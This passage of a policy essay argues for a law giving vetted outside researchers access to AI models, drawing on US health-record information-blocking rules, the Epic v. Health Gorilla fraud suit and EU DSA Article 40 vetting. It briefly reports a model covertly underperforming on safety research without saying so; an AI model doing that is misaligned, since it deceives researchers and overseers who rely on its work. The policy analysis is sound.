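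The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted organisations could vouch for applicants, or that developers could run a transparent appeals process for people they had suspended. Vouching protects an account before the work starts but favours people with ties to an institution. Anyone can use an appeals process, though a researcher may lose weeks of work before winning an appeal.

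In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities. Some companies also had safe harbours for conventional security research, but Longpre and colleagues complained that companies could keep the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers would therefore find out only after doing the work whether a safe harbour protected them.

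*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, rules of conduct for researchers, and disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them. It also proposes shared infrastructure for passing reports on, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's.

By August 2026, several labs were voluntarily running programmes with a safe harbour or support for vetted researchers, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. These programmes are an improvement on 2024, but the developer still decides who qualifies.

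A developer's promise also cannot protect a researcher from anyone else. US copyright rules, for instance, let good-faith security researchers bypass some technical locks, but this permission is not a defence under other laws, including the main federal hacking law.

Under a ban on interference, a developer that offered no safe harbour might be breaking the law if the lack of one was likely to deter researchers, because an omission can count as a practice. The developer could still set conditions, but it would have to justify them.

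### A safeguard that refuses the researcher's prompts

A team measuring how well a model's safeguards work needs them switched on, because each refusal is part of its data. But a team studying whether the underlying model could help someone carry out a cyberattack will learn little if a filter stops every question.

For the second team, the filter meets the definition fairly easily, because it inhibits the research and the developer should know that it will. In draft guidance quoted by disclose.io, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges that security research and misuse "may not be easily distinguished" without more context. The developer's best defense would be an exception like the one for preventing harm.

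That exception should probably depend on whether the developer could have used a narrower safeguard, such as offering verified researchers a version with lighter filters. NIST already suggests staged releases, in which verified organisations get access to a model's ability to find vulnerabilities before other users do. A developer that gives its own contractors a version with lighter filters would struggle to justify limiting a qualified outsider to the public one.

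The developer might also claim that state law required the filter. disclose.io found that none of the state measures requires one, so the "required by law" element would not help the developer. It recommends that other states copy Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack, which covers only access without authorisation or beyond what the owner allowed. Under that definition, developers do not have to plan for authorised tests as a catastrophic risk. They may still block those tests, and only a safe harbour would stop them from treating the tests as misuse.

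Hugging Face's staff ran into filters like these when they investigated the July 2026 break-in, but they were using the models as tools rather than studying them. A ban that protects only research on a model would not have helped them. Extending it to all research that uses a model would cover most security professionals and many people who have nothing to do with AI safety. An access law probably has to leave out people who use models only as tools, or protect them in a separate provision.

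### A retired model

Developers retire old models partly to free computing power for new ones. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that about a hundred papers had used. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticised the decision in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023). After protests, OpenAI kept Codex available through its programme for researchers.

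Read literally, the definition covers retiring a model, because the developer knows that nobody can study a closed model once it is switched off. But if the law banned retirement, developers would have to run every old model indefinitely, perhaps for a handful of users.

When a hospital replaces its record software, it still has to produce the old records, because the duty applies to the data rather than the program. A similar law could require AI developers to preserve a model's weights and run the model again when a qualified researcher needs it. Storing the weights is cheap compared with keeping the model running. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This keeps later study possible but does not give anyone a right to conduct it. A developer could also claim that a request was infeasible if restoring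 a very old model required hardware it no longer had.

Small changes to a model that is still running can also ruin a study. If the developer updates the model or a filter mid-study without announcing it, the researcher may mistake the effect of the update for a finding. The developer has much less excuse here, because announcing a change takes almost no effort. The omission is like the vendor's refusal to publish its system's address.

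### Poor work that looks like an honest effort

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. An outside researcher using such a model would get an answer every time and have no refusal to complain about, so a duty to answer requests would not address the problem.

A ban on interference might cover a model that itself interferes with research, though not easily. Only the developer can be an actor, so the practice would have to be its decision to train or release the model in that form. The ban would also have to protect research that uses a model, at least when the subject is AI safety. The developer's state of mind would be the hardest element to establish, since it may not know that its model behaves this way.

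The choice between the two standards of knowledge matters most here. If the law treated developers like hospitals, they would be liable only for conduct they knew was unreasonable, so a developer that never tested for the problem would not be liable. The "should know" standard gives developers a reason to test. OpenAI's report makes it much harder for a developer to argue that nobody would have thought to look. A developer that finds the problem and does not disclose it would have little defence under either standard, because researchers who knew about it could check the work or use a different model.

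## Who may ask for access and who decides

A law that protects good-faith safety research has to define who counts as a researcher. It could give access to anyone who declares an approved purpose and penalize false declarations later, or it could require someone to vet the applicant and the project before access begins. US health record networks rely mainly on the declared purpose when a provider requests records to treat a patient. The EU vets researchers who want internal data from large online platforms.

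### Records released for treatment

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need records from another hospital within minutes, too soon for a committee to approve the request. Networks therefore do most of their checking in advance. A clinic signs up with a health information network, which is supposed to confirm that it is a real provider. The network belongs to a framework that sets common rules for many networks. Two of the largest frameworks are the government-backed TEFCA and the private Carequality. Once connected, the clinic can label a request "treatment", and the hospital holding the record normally sends it without asking for proof.

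A hospital that hesitates over an odd-looking request risks a complaint of information blocking. Healthcare Dive points out that hospitals therefore depend on the network's vetting to keep impostors out.

### Epic's suit against Health Gorilla

On 13 January 2026, Epic sued Health Gorilla, a network that belongs to both frameworks, and several of its clients in a federal court in California. Three health systems and OCHIN, a health IT provider, joined as plaintiffs. They allege that the clients obtained nearly 300,000 records by posing as healthcare providers, then marketed the records to lawyers looking for people to join mass lawsuits. The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla* lists the claims, which include fraud, breach of contract and violations of the main federal hacking law.

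The complaint describes shell companies, fictitious websites and fake provider identification numbers, according to TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla*. One defendant, RavillaMed, sells care management for chronic illness. It allegedly took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent far fewer back. A clinic that treats patients produces records, so Epic inferred from the imbalance that RavillaMed might not be treating anyone. The plaintiffs also say that defendants uploaded clinically useless documents to appear to be treating patients.

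If the allegations are true, the fraud showed only in the pattern across thousands of requests, because each request on its own looked like one from a busy clinic.

Another defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, settled in March. In an agreed judgment, it admitted that its plan to monitor patients remotely and manage their chronic conditions "did not happen". It had instead requested and summarised medical records and passed them to law firms, while telling the networks that the records were for treatment. Its predecessor company had similarly supplied law firms since 2022. OPEN MINDS reported that the court entered the judgment on 20 March, permanently barring GuardDog from TEFCA and Carequality. The judgment also orders GuardDog to delete the records it obtained, but does not retrieve the copies that law firms already have.

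GuardDog also said it had believed that this use of the records was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about it. Health Gorilla answered that GuardDog never claimed to have told it about the use. Days later, the two companies put out a joint press release in which a co-owner of GuardDog said that the patients had signed authorisations and that its services had been for treatment. This is hard to reconcile with the judgment. GuardDog had a reason to sign the judgment, which released it from the suit, and Health Gorilla had an obvious interest in the press release.

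Health Gorilla says GuardDog gave it the same assurances in 21 recorded meetings. That may help Health Gorilla in court, but it reflects poorly on the vetting, because a network could apparently question a client 21 times without learning that the client's main business was supplying law firms.

Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing and says it suspended the connections as soon as it learned of Epic's concerns. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs should have used the dispute process in the frameworks' contracts (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*). RavillaMed and another defendant, LlamaLab, filed a separate motion to dismiss (Keeler 2026, *Epic v. Health Gorilla*). Health Gorilla also accuses Epic of using the suit to deter competitors and limit access to health data. Epic has a commercial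 interest in who can extract records from its software, so its suspicion of a rival network deserves some caution, but GuardDog's admission shows that at least some of it was justified.

On 3 June, however, the plaintiffs dropped their claims against SelfRx, a company that managed chronic conditions and closed in 2025. Healthcare Dive quotes Health Gorilla as saying that the plaintiffs cannot bring those claims again. Epic had accused SelfRx of taking more than 100,000 records. "I do not know who took those over 100,000 patient records," wrote its founder, Martin Hensel. He swore that SelfRx had requested records for 21 patients and received fewer than 100 documents, covering 15 of them.

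Epic maintains that somebody took the records using SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory. SelfRx had worked with a data broker called Unit 387, also a defendant, but Hensel said he never gave the broker or Health Gorilla permission to request records in his company's name. He also said nobody had SelfRx sign the contract meant to govern its connection. GuardDog similarly complained that Unit 387 had requested records under its predecessor's name without its knowledge. If these accounts are right, the network failed to establish who was requesting records or why.

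The case was still pending in late November 2026. Health Gorilla also faces related suits over data breaches and has asked a federal panel to move nine of them to a single court in Florida (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order*).

### Closer oversight of TEFCA

In January 2026, more than 75 health systems wrote to federal officials about impostors on the exchange networks. They argued that the current system, in which requesters vouch for their own purposes and each network polices its own clients, could not protect patients. The total number of records carried by TEFCA had grown from about 10 million by January 2025 to nearly 500 million by February 2026, according to HHS (2026), and it passed 1 billion that June.

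On 26 June, ONC announced a new contract to check that organisations on TEFCA follow its rules. HHS said ONC was also conducting extra reviews of the networks and their participants, and would refer possible fraud or information blocking to investigators, including the Department of Justice. The contractor, Alliance Global Tech, will earn up to $5.62 million over five years, including about $1.28 million in the first year (Fierce Healthcare's *HHS announces new oversight measures for TEFCA, touts 1B health records exchanged*). The company reportedly uses AI to flag participants for human review.

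That is a small budget for a network that has exchanged a billion records, though software could probably spot a requester that takes thousands of records and returns hardly any. The measures still base access on the requester's stated purpose, but they improve the chance of catching a false statement afterwards.

This may be the best available compromise for emergency care, where patients could die during slow vetting. Safety research is rarely so urgent. Most studies of a model can wait a few weeks for approval, so an access law can require applicants to be vetted first.

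### Vetting under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these services to give vetted researchers access to internal data, such as data on how a platform recommends posts. No other law in force comes closer to a general right of access for outside AI safety researchers.

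Researchers apply to a national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to grant access. For Meta, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. A team in Spain can apply through the Spanish coordinator, which makes a first assessment and forwards it to the Irish coordinator.

The project must study either systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, or the measures platforms take against them. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which can be a university or a non-profit body whose main aim is research. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and show that they need the data they request. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

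Applicants describe how they will protect the data, and the coordinator sets security conditions based on how sensitive the data is. The coordinator can let the research team receive a copy or require it to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse data without taking the raw files away.

If the application passes, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request with a deadline. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose at least one alternative, either another route to the same data or different data that would be sufficient for the research. The coordinator then has another 15 days to decide.

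Suppose a team wants to know whether a video app steers teenagers towards extreme diets, and asks for the code that ranks videos. The platform might object that the code is a trade secret and offer records of what the app showed to a sample of teenage accounts. The coordinator would decide whether the team could answer its question with those records, which may well be more useful than the code. If the platform offered only monthly totals, the coordinator could insist on the original request.

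The duty to propose an alternative makes it harder for a platform to use security as a pretext for avoiding scrutiny. The platform has to describe some form of access that would be safe, and a useless proposal gives the coordinator evidence about its motives.

Researchers could first apply on 29 October 2025, three years after the Act passed, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Those rules also require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold, because outsiders cannot request data they don't know exists. The coordinator normally has 80 working days to decide on an application. For the first applicants, that period ran until about late February 2026, and the platform's own deadline would begin only then.

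Such delays would do more damage in AI. A developer may replace a model or change its filters within four months, and the team would then get access to a different system from the one it applied to study. Article 40 approval also covers only the project in the application, so a researcher must apply again to study a second question. Under an access law, a team could instead pass vetting once, for a year or two, and register each new project with a short notice. It would go through the longer procedure again only if a project needed deeper access than the team already had.

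### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission's enforcement so far has concerned a different part of Article 40, which covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as posts. Researchers at non-profit organisations qualify for this data even if they do not belong to a research organisation. They apply directly to the platform, which decides whether they meet the conditions.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three violations, including failing to give researchers access to public data. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data with automated tools, and its application process created unnecessary barriers. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier. X has challenged the fine in court.

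In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable data. Meta disagreed that it had broken the law. TikTok said it had given almost 1,000 research teams access to data, and that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides.

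All three cases arose under the procedure for public data, in which the platform judges the applications. That is some evidence against letting the regulated company decide, but the comparison is not fair, because this procedure had been running for much longer than the other. X's terms of service resemble those of AI developers. Such terms may forbid research that the law allows, so an access law should say that a researcher's rights override them.

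### Who should choose the researchers

Developers should be able to object to an application but not reject it. They know their models best and may recognise a dangerous request that an official would miss. But a developer that decides which researchers get access can turn away the ones most likely to embarrass it, and outsiders will rarely be able to prove why.

A regulator has no product to defend, and it can fine a developer that refuses to comply. But governments buy AI systems and compete with one another over them, and some findings will embarrass officials who approved or promoted a model. Capacity is a problem too. Ireland's coordinator handles applications concerning most of the largest platforms, and a California regulator could face a similar load because several leading AI developers are based there.

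An independent body, perhaps modelled on the panels that review research grants, could recruit people who understand the experiments. Harrington and Vermeulen proposed such an intermediary in 2024. Its independence would depend on who pays for it. Health Gorilla is also an intermediary, but its clients include the companies it is supposed to vet, so strict vetting costs it business. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would instead face pressure to favour developers, because the developers they assess would hire them. Public money or a fixed levy on developers should fund a body that approves researchers, and its income should not depend on how many applications it approves.

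Dividing the job would probably work best. The independent body would vet researchers and approve projects. The developer could object within a fixed time, on listed grounds, and would have to propose an alternative, as platforms do under Article 40. A regulator would settle any remaining disputes and penalise developers that ignored the outcome.

However, vetting everyone would be excessive. A researcher who only wants to send ordinary queries to a public model gets little more than a paying customer does, apart from protection against a lawsuit or a closed account. For such a researcher, a stated purpose could be enough, provided that the researcher registers under a verified identity and the developer can still suspend the account when it has evidence of abuse. The developer's usual filters would still apply to any impostor who registered.

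The case for vetting begins when researchers get more than customers do, such as a version with lighter filters or access to the model's internals. A false declaration could then do harm that a court could not undo. A competitor could pose as a safety team to learn how a model works, much as GuardDog posed as a clinic. The size of its requests would not expose it, because a serious evaluation may also need a million answers. The duty to publish might help, since a team that keeps asking for access but never publishes deserves closer scrutiny.

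Vetting a team also does little good if somebody else can use its account, as the SelfRx episode suggests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among seven categories of security risk. The paper, which Google supported, draws on workshops with experts, including staff of frontier developers. An access law could require approvals to name the individuals who will use the model and to expire when the project ends. The approving body should also contact those people directly before access begins. By Hensel's account, a call to him would have revealed that SelfRx had never signed the contract meant to govern its connection to Carequality.

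### Researchers with ties to the industry

Article 40 requires independence from commercial interests in general. Applied strictly to AI, that test could exclude many of the most capable people. Researchers move between universities and developers, some keep shares in a former employer, and developers fund some academic work with computing credits. Hurel and colleagues also describe a growing group of outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that specialise in evaluating frontier models and that developers increasingly rely on. Because the AI field is small, a panel of qualified reviewers would also have conflicts of interest.

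A narrower rule would consider only a researcher's ties to the developer under study. Researchers who own shares in that developer, or receive a large part of their income from it, may be too lenient, while those who work for a competitor may be too harsh and could also pass technical secrets to their employer. Both groups should be ineligible for deeper access to that developer's models, though they could still study other developers' models. For weaker ties, such as an old grant, disclosure in the application and in the published paper would usually be enough.

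The rule has to apply to donors too. If a rival's founder paid for a non-profit group's research, the group might be honest and still tend to choose questions that suit the rival. Disclosure lets the approving body ask about this. The body could admit the group on condition that the group publishes its research plan before seeing any results, which would make selective reporting easier to notice.

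### Researchers from other countries

Article 40 requires the research to concern risks in the EU but has no nationality test, so foreign researchers who meet the other conditions can apply. The June 2026 order that barred non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models shows that a US access law might not be as open.

A nationality limit on ordinary queries makes little sense if the developer sells the same service abroad. A student in Nairobi who can buy access to a model should also be able to register as a researcher. Nationality is also a crude test for deeper access. A hostile state could recruit a citizen or set up a domestic front company, while a passport rule would exclude foreign staff at the universities best equipped to do the work. Checks on an applicant's employer, funders and security arrangements address the risk more directly.

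Export controls may still forbid a developer to show certain technology to foreign nationals. The access law could excuse a refusal to the extent that these controls require it, and make the developer cite the legal provision. A team with one affected member could then continue without that person instead of losing its access. The developer should also have to offer the affected researcher whatever shallower access is lawful.

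### Small groups without secure premises

If each team had to supply its own secure facility, the law would in practice reserve deeper access for large institutions and for the companies that already work with developers. A university may have a data protection office, locked rooms and staff who can answer a long security questionnaire, but three researchers sharing a rented office do not, even though they may be the ones who find a flaw.

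The secure processing environment in the EU's rules suggests a solution, because the place where researchers work can provide the security. A public computing centre or a willing university could host an environment for many teams, which would connect remotely or visit in person. The approving body would inspect the host once, then check only each small team's identity, interests and project. Somebody would have to pay the host, and teams may also need grants for computing costs.

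Developers could provide the environment themselves, much as Illinois lets them require auditors to read sensitive documents on their premises. This is quicker to arrange and keeps the material in one place. But a developer that can watch each experiment may learn about an unwelcome result before the researcher has finished checking it, and could change the model in the meantime. An independent host reduces this risk, though the developer will often still run the model and see the queries. If the developer's own environment is the only safe option, the law could allow the developer to use the logs only for security, and bar the teams responsible for the model from reading them until the researchers report.

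Security requirements should also increase with the depth of access. Hurel and colleagues want the industry to agree on common tiers. A team could then prepare once for a known standard instead of negotiating with each developer, which would especially help small groups. Ordinary queries might require little more than a protected account and a plan for storing dangerous outputs. Requiring a secure room for them would not make the model more secure, because any customer can send the same queries from a laptop.

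## The infeasibility exception and how it can be misused

Even after a research team passes vetting, the developer can write back that it cannot do what the team asks. This will sometimes be true, for instance when the developer has too few engineers to support another outside team. The health data rules excuse such refusals under the infeasibility exception, but ONC has come to suspect that record vendors also use the exception to keep competitors out.

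### From request to refusal

Suppose a clinic hires a small company whose software finds patients overdue for cancer screening. The company asks the clinic's record vendor, which also sells a screening tool, for a live feed of the clinic's records.

The manner exception applies first. Under it, the vendor must supply the records in the manner requested, here the live feed, unless it is technically unable to or the two sides cannot agree on terms. If they agree, the text of the exception does not limit the price or the licence, because ONC wanted to leave room for bargaining.

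If they cannot agree, the vendor must offer the same records in another manner. The exception, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, ranks the alternatives:

1. Certified technology that the requester specifies.
2. A standard that the requester specifies, published by the federal government or an accredited standards body.
3. Another machine-readable format that both sides accept, with whatever the requester needs to interpret it.

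The vendor may move down the list only when it is technically unable to use the option above. A vendor that dictates the manner to the company has not met the exception, according to ONC's December 2025 guidance note, *What role does a “requestor” play under the alternative manner condition*.

Every option delivers the same information. McDermott Will & Schulte note that ONC reads the exception as generally requiring all the data requested, so the vendor could not send a summary of each patient's record instead. Under a similar rule, an AI developer asked for access to a model's internals could not substitute a larger allowance of ordinary queries.

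If the company turns down every alternative, the vendor can no longer rely on the manner exception, which only excuses limits on how an actor fulfils a request. The vendor must then claim infeasibility and, according to the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), give the company its reasons in writing within ten business days of receiving the request.

That deadline fits badly with the rules on licences, which give a vendor 30 business days to negotiate one. If the company asks for the records and a licence on the same day, a vendor that uses all 30 days will miss the deadline for claiming infeasibility by four weeks. A careful vendor might therefore send its refusal before the talks end. An access law could avoid this by capping the length of negotiations and counting the deadline for a refusal from the day they end.

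It would also need its own ranking of alternatives, because the US does not certify research interfaces for AI models. Remote access through a research API could come first, followed by work in an independent secure environment. As a last resort, the developer's staff could run the researchers' code and return the output.

### Limits on price and terms

Once the vendor moves to the alternatives, its charges and contract terms must satisfy the fees and licensing exceptions.

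Under the fees exception, a vendor may recover its costs and make a reasonable profit. Its fees must be based on objective criteria, applied uniformly to similar requesters, and must be related to the cost of providing access. It may not charge a company more for being a competitor or recover the same cost twice. If a vendor spends $60,000 a year running an interface for 20 companies, it could justify charging each of them $3,000 plus a modest profit, but not charging one of them $50,000 for selling a rival screening tool.

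A vendor cannot use the exception to charge patients for electronic access to their own records, or to charge a clinic for exporting its data with the certified export tool when the clinic changes vendors. Charges for switching were among the main complaints in ONC's 2015 report.

The licensing exception applies to things such as interface specifications. A vendor may charge a licensee a royalty for the value of the technology itself, but not for the vendor's control over records that the licensee cannot get elsewhere. The vendor may not require the licensee to stay out of the vendor's market, deal only with the vendor, buy unrelated licences or hand over intellectual property. It may ask for a nondisclosure agreement, but the agreement must list everything the vendor claims as a trade secret and restrict only what is necessary to protect those secrets.

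Most of these limits would suit an access law with little change. For example, a developer could ask researchers to keep a model's design confidential, but could not use an agreement that covered everything they learned during the project. The law should also state that a model's dangerous behaviour is not a trade secret, or developers will list it as one.

The fee limits need more work. The health rule doesn't let vendors charge for income they gave up for reasons unrelated to the access. Sending another copy of a record displaces almost no other business, so this wording rarely matters for health data. But an AI developer whose chips are fully booked could argue that each hour of research displaces an hour of paid use, and that this loss is directly related to the access. If the law accepted that argument, researchers would pay full commercial rates. A better rule would let developers charge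 researchers only the cost of running the chips, and would limit how much computing power they must provide at that price.

### The five conditions

To use the infeasibility exception, an actor must meet one of five conditions as well as the deadline for its written reply.

The first condition covers uncontrollable events, such as disasters, wars, strikes, internet outages and acts of a public authority. The event must actually impair the actor's ability to fulfil the request, so a hospital could not cite a storm that left its computers running. An AI developer could use a similar condition during an outage, or after an export order like the one issued in June 2026.

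Segmentation covers data that the actor cannot clearly separate from data it must or may withhold. For example, a scanned file might mix ordinary test results with notes that a privacy law forbids the hospital to release. A developer would face the same difficulty if researchers asked for real conversations that a model's filter had blocked and the developer could not reliably remove the users' personal details. Testing the filter only with the researchers' own prompts would avoid this difficulty.

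The third-party modification condition lets an actor refuse someone who wants to change records as well as read them. The condition does not apply when a health care provider makes the request to a company that handles data on the provider's behalf, as a record vendor often does.

The nearest equivalent in AI is fine-tuning, but fine-tuning for research changes a copy of the model, which the researchers can discard while customers go on using the original. A program that writes to a patient's record, by contrast, changes what the next doctor reads, and a mistake could injure somebody. A fine-tuned copy may be dangerous for other reasons, such as weaker safeguards, but the developer can raise those under a security exception. An access law therefore does not need a separate condition for modification.

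ONC calls the most general condition "infeasible under the circumstances". Before replying, the actor must make a written record showing that it considered:

- what the data is and why the requester may need it
- the cost of complying
- its own financial and technical resources
- whether it gives the same access to its own companies, customers and partners
- whether it controls a predominant platform or network
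- why it could not use the manner exception

An organization claiming that a request is infeasible cannot use as a reason that the access would help a competitor or reduce its own fees. A small clinic with one part-time technician could often show that a request is infeasible. A large AI developer usually could not, since it has plenty of money and may already give similar access to partners.

The vendor in the screening example would probably choose the last condition, manner exception exhausted. To meet it, the vendor must have been unable to agree on terms for the live feed or technically unable to supply it. The vendor must also have offered at least two alternatives, including one that used certified technology or a published standard. Finally, it must not provide the same access to "a substantial number" of others who are "similarly situated" to the company.

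ONC added this condition in January 2024. Vendors had worried that a requester could reject every standard interface, demand a custom one, and then accuse them of information blocking when they declined to build it. That worry was reasonable, and AI developers likewise should not have to build a new research tool for every team that dislikes the existing ones.

### How a vendor could exploit the wording

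The vendor could first quote $500,000 a year for the live feed and, when the company declined, record that the two sides had failed to agree. It could then offer the standard interface and a weekly file, neither of which updates often enough for the company's software. After the company declined those too, the vendor would write that the request was infeasible. Its records would show an offer, two alternatives and a prompt reply.

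This trick is legally weaker than it looks. ONC told the industry in February 2026 that the manner exception already excludes take-it-or-leave-it contracts and unconscionable terms, and that such contracts would probably count as interference in themselves. But to challenge such a contract, the company would have to know this and be willing to pay for a dispute with a vendor it depends on.

Even without asking a high price, an AI developer could prevent an agreement by offering a university team free access in return for a veto over publication, knowing that the university would have to refuse. The best protection is probably a standard contract written by the body that approves researchers. A developer that rejected this contract could not cite the lack of an agreement as a reason to refuse access, unless it showed that the project needed special terms.

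The vendor can also dispute the comparison with other requesters. Suppose ten of its business partners already have live feeds. The vendor might say that their feeds cover fewer types of data, so they are not "the same". It might argue that ten is not a substantial number when it has 3,000 customers. Or it might say that the partners have worked with it for years and so are not similarly situated to a newcomer.

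The rules prohibit some of these distinctions. In deciding who is similarly situated, the vendor may not discriminate by a health care provider's type or size, or against a company because it competes with the vendor. But the rules don't list length of relationship as a prohibited basis, and using it can have much the same effect as excluding competitors, since a new competitor will rarely have a long relationship with the vendor.

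If the screening company also wanted to add reminders to patients' records, the vendor could try to refuse under the modification condition. That should fail, because the company is working for the clinic and the condition would not cover the clinic's request. But ONC lets a vendor verify that such a request comes from the provider. A vendor could keep asking for confirmation, or treat the request as the company's own and refuse it.

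### Suspicions and evidence

ONC knew about some of these weaknesses before it adopted the wording. Its original 2023 proposal for the exhausted condition would have required vendors to offer every alternative on the list. ONC also asked the public whether "similarly situated" might let actors discriminate by size or type, and whether a fixed threshold, such as more than one other requester, would be clearer than "substantial number". It chose the vaguer wording and required vendors to offer only two alternatives. In the same consultation, commenters warned that vendors might use the modification condition to restrict access too broadly.

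By December 2025, ONC's view had changed. In its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025), ONC said it was concerned that actors were telling requesters the exhausted condition applied when the actors had not explored terms for the manner requested, or had not tried two alternatives. It was also concerned that actors were misusing the terms "same", "substantial number" and "similarly situated" to deny requesters interfaces that others already had. It suspected that vendors were using the modification condition to shut out companies that health care providers wanted to use, a concern it called "extremely acute".

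ONC based these suspicions on replies to a government request for information, questions submitted through its website, and other feedback. It did not name a vendor or count the refusals. This evidence is better than the warnings of 2023 because it came after people had experience of the conditions in use, but it consists of complaints that ONC had not publicly tested. The enforcement record does not show whether the complaints were justified, because the government had not levied any penalties by March 2026.

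Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, reported that fewer exchanges complained of blocking, although ONC thought some companies might still do it frequently. These survey results do not settle whether vendors misuse the exception, because a vendor that claimed infeasibility to a handful of competitors could do serious damage without changing the overall figure much.

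In its October 2026 statement, the EHR Association did not explain its objections to ONC's proposed changes. Its members sell the software at issue, so they have an interest in keeping the exceptions broad. They may also have a fair point about the cost of tailoring access to every requester.

Better evidence would require someone to collect the refusals. A vendor sends its reasons only to the requester and does not have to send them to ONC. One commenter on an earlier proposal suggested that ONC require public reporting of every infeasibility claim and set up an independent review and appeals process. ONC recorded the suggestion but did not propose it.

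Public reporting of refusals would be a large task for health data, because the rules cover many thousands of hospitals, doctors and vendors. An access law would cover only a few AI developers. They could send the regulator a copy of each refusal, and the regulator could publish the stated reasons without the researchers' names. If one developer refused half its requests as infeasible and a similar company refused almost none on those grounds, the regulator would know whose refusals to examine.

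### The changes proposed in December 2025

The proposed rule, known as HTI-5, would have closed most of the gaps:

| | Text in force | ONC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing third parties that want to modify records | Allowed, with an exception for some requests from providers | No longer a ground for infeasibility |
| Alternatives to offer under the exhausted condition | At least two | All three |
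| Comparison under the exhausted condition | The same access, given to a substantial number of similarly situated requesters | Analogous access, given to any other requester |
| Agreed terms for the manner requested | No stated limits | Market rate, no contracts of adhesion, no unconscionable terms |

ONC chose "analogous" because some actors might read "same" as "identical". If a vendor lets one company write to records through an interface, for example, it could no longer refuse another company's request for the same feature as infeasible under this condition. ONC used "any" to mean at least one, so neither the vendor with ten partners on live feeds nor a vendor with only one could use this condition.

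ONC thought the modification condition had become unnecessary. Since late 2023, ONC had seen rapid growth in technology that lets different vendors' systems write to each other securely. Vendors worried about corrupt data or a specific security threat could still rely on other exceptions, and those facing an undue burden could still show that a request was infeasible under the circumstances.

McDermott Will & Schulte explain that, under the proposal, a contract of adhesion is a standard or take-it-or-leave-it contract that the other side has no realistic chance to negotiate. Copying the proposal's ban on these contracts into an access law could hurt small research groups, which often prefer standard contracts because they have no lawyers to negotiate for them. The contract suggested above would also be a standard contract. The law should instead ban particular terms, such as a veto over publication.

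ONC also put forward more drastic options. It could delete the exhausted condition if comments showed that new wording would not stop the abuse. It could also apply the limits on fees and licences to every agreement, including those on the manner requested. That would end the vendor's freedom to set any price for the live feed, but it would also prevent two large companies from striking an unusual bargain that suited both.

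HTI-5 was mainly meant to reduce regulation, and it would have removed more than half of the certification requirements. But the newsletter writer healthapiguy pointed out in *HTI-5* that the rule's information blocking changes would have increased the burden, with fewer exceptions and narrower conditions.

The public could comment until 27 February 2026, but the final rule in October left out the information blocking changes. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026) reported that ONC had also scaled back its certification plans. According to the EHR Association, ONC deferred the information blocking changes to allow more time to consider them. That is a trade body's account of an agency's motives, but it fits with ONC's decision to postpone the changes rather than reject them.

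### Two research groups out of forty

To see how the two versions differ, suppose an access law copied the exhausted condition and an independent body had approved 40 research groups to study one developer's model. All 40 can send queries, and two of them can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

A third group, at a small university, also asks for the activations. Its last paper embarrassed the developer. The two sides cannot agree on terms for remote access, so the developer offers two alternatives. The group can work at the developer's offices, or it can send in its code and have the developer's staff return the activations. The group cannot afford the travel and does not want the staff to see its tests in advance, so it declines both. Eight business days after the original request, the developer writes that the request is infeasible.

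Under the current wording, the developer would probably win. It tried to reach agreement, offered two alternatives and replied on time. If the alternatives were genuine, the case would depend on the comparison, and two groups out of 40 do not look like a substantial number.

The group could argue that the comparison should include only teams with the skills to study activations. If just five of the 40 have those skills, the developer has given access to two of the five. But the developer could reply that no team similarly situated to the university group has access, because both teams with access also test its models under contract before release.

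An access law could list grounds on which developers may not distinguish between research groups, as the health rules do. If it adapted the health list directly, a developer could not treat a group differently because it is small, is a university or works with a competitor. The developer could still treat a group differently for having published criticism, because ONC had no reason to consider that when writing rules for health records. An access law should add that ground to the list.

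Under the proposed wording, the developer's claim of infeasibility fails because at least one other group can read the activations, however many cannot. The two teams' contracts make no difference, because "any other individual or entity" includes contractors. The developer might claim that the two teams read the activations of a slightly older version of the model, but that access would still be analogous.

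A developer that lost on this condition could still claim a security exception or try to show that the request was infeasible under the circumstances. Suppose supporting each group costs $400,000 a year in computing power and staff time. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in the Illinois law, that is less than 0.1% of revenue, so the infeasibility claim would almost certainly fail.

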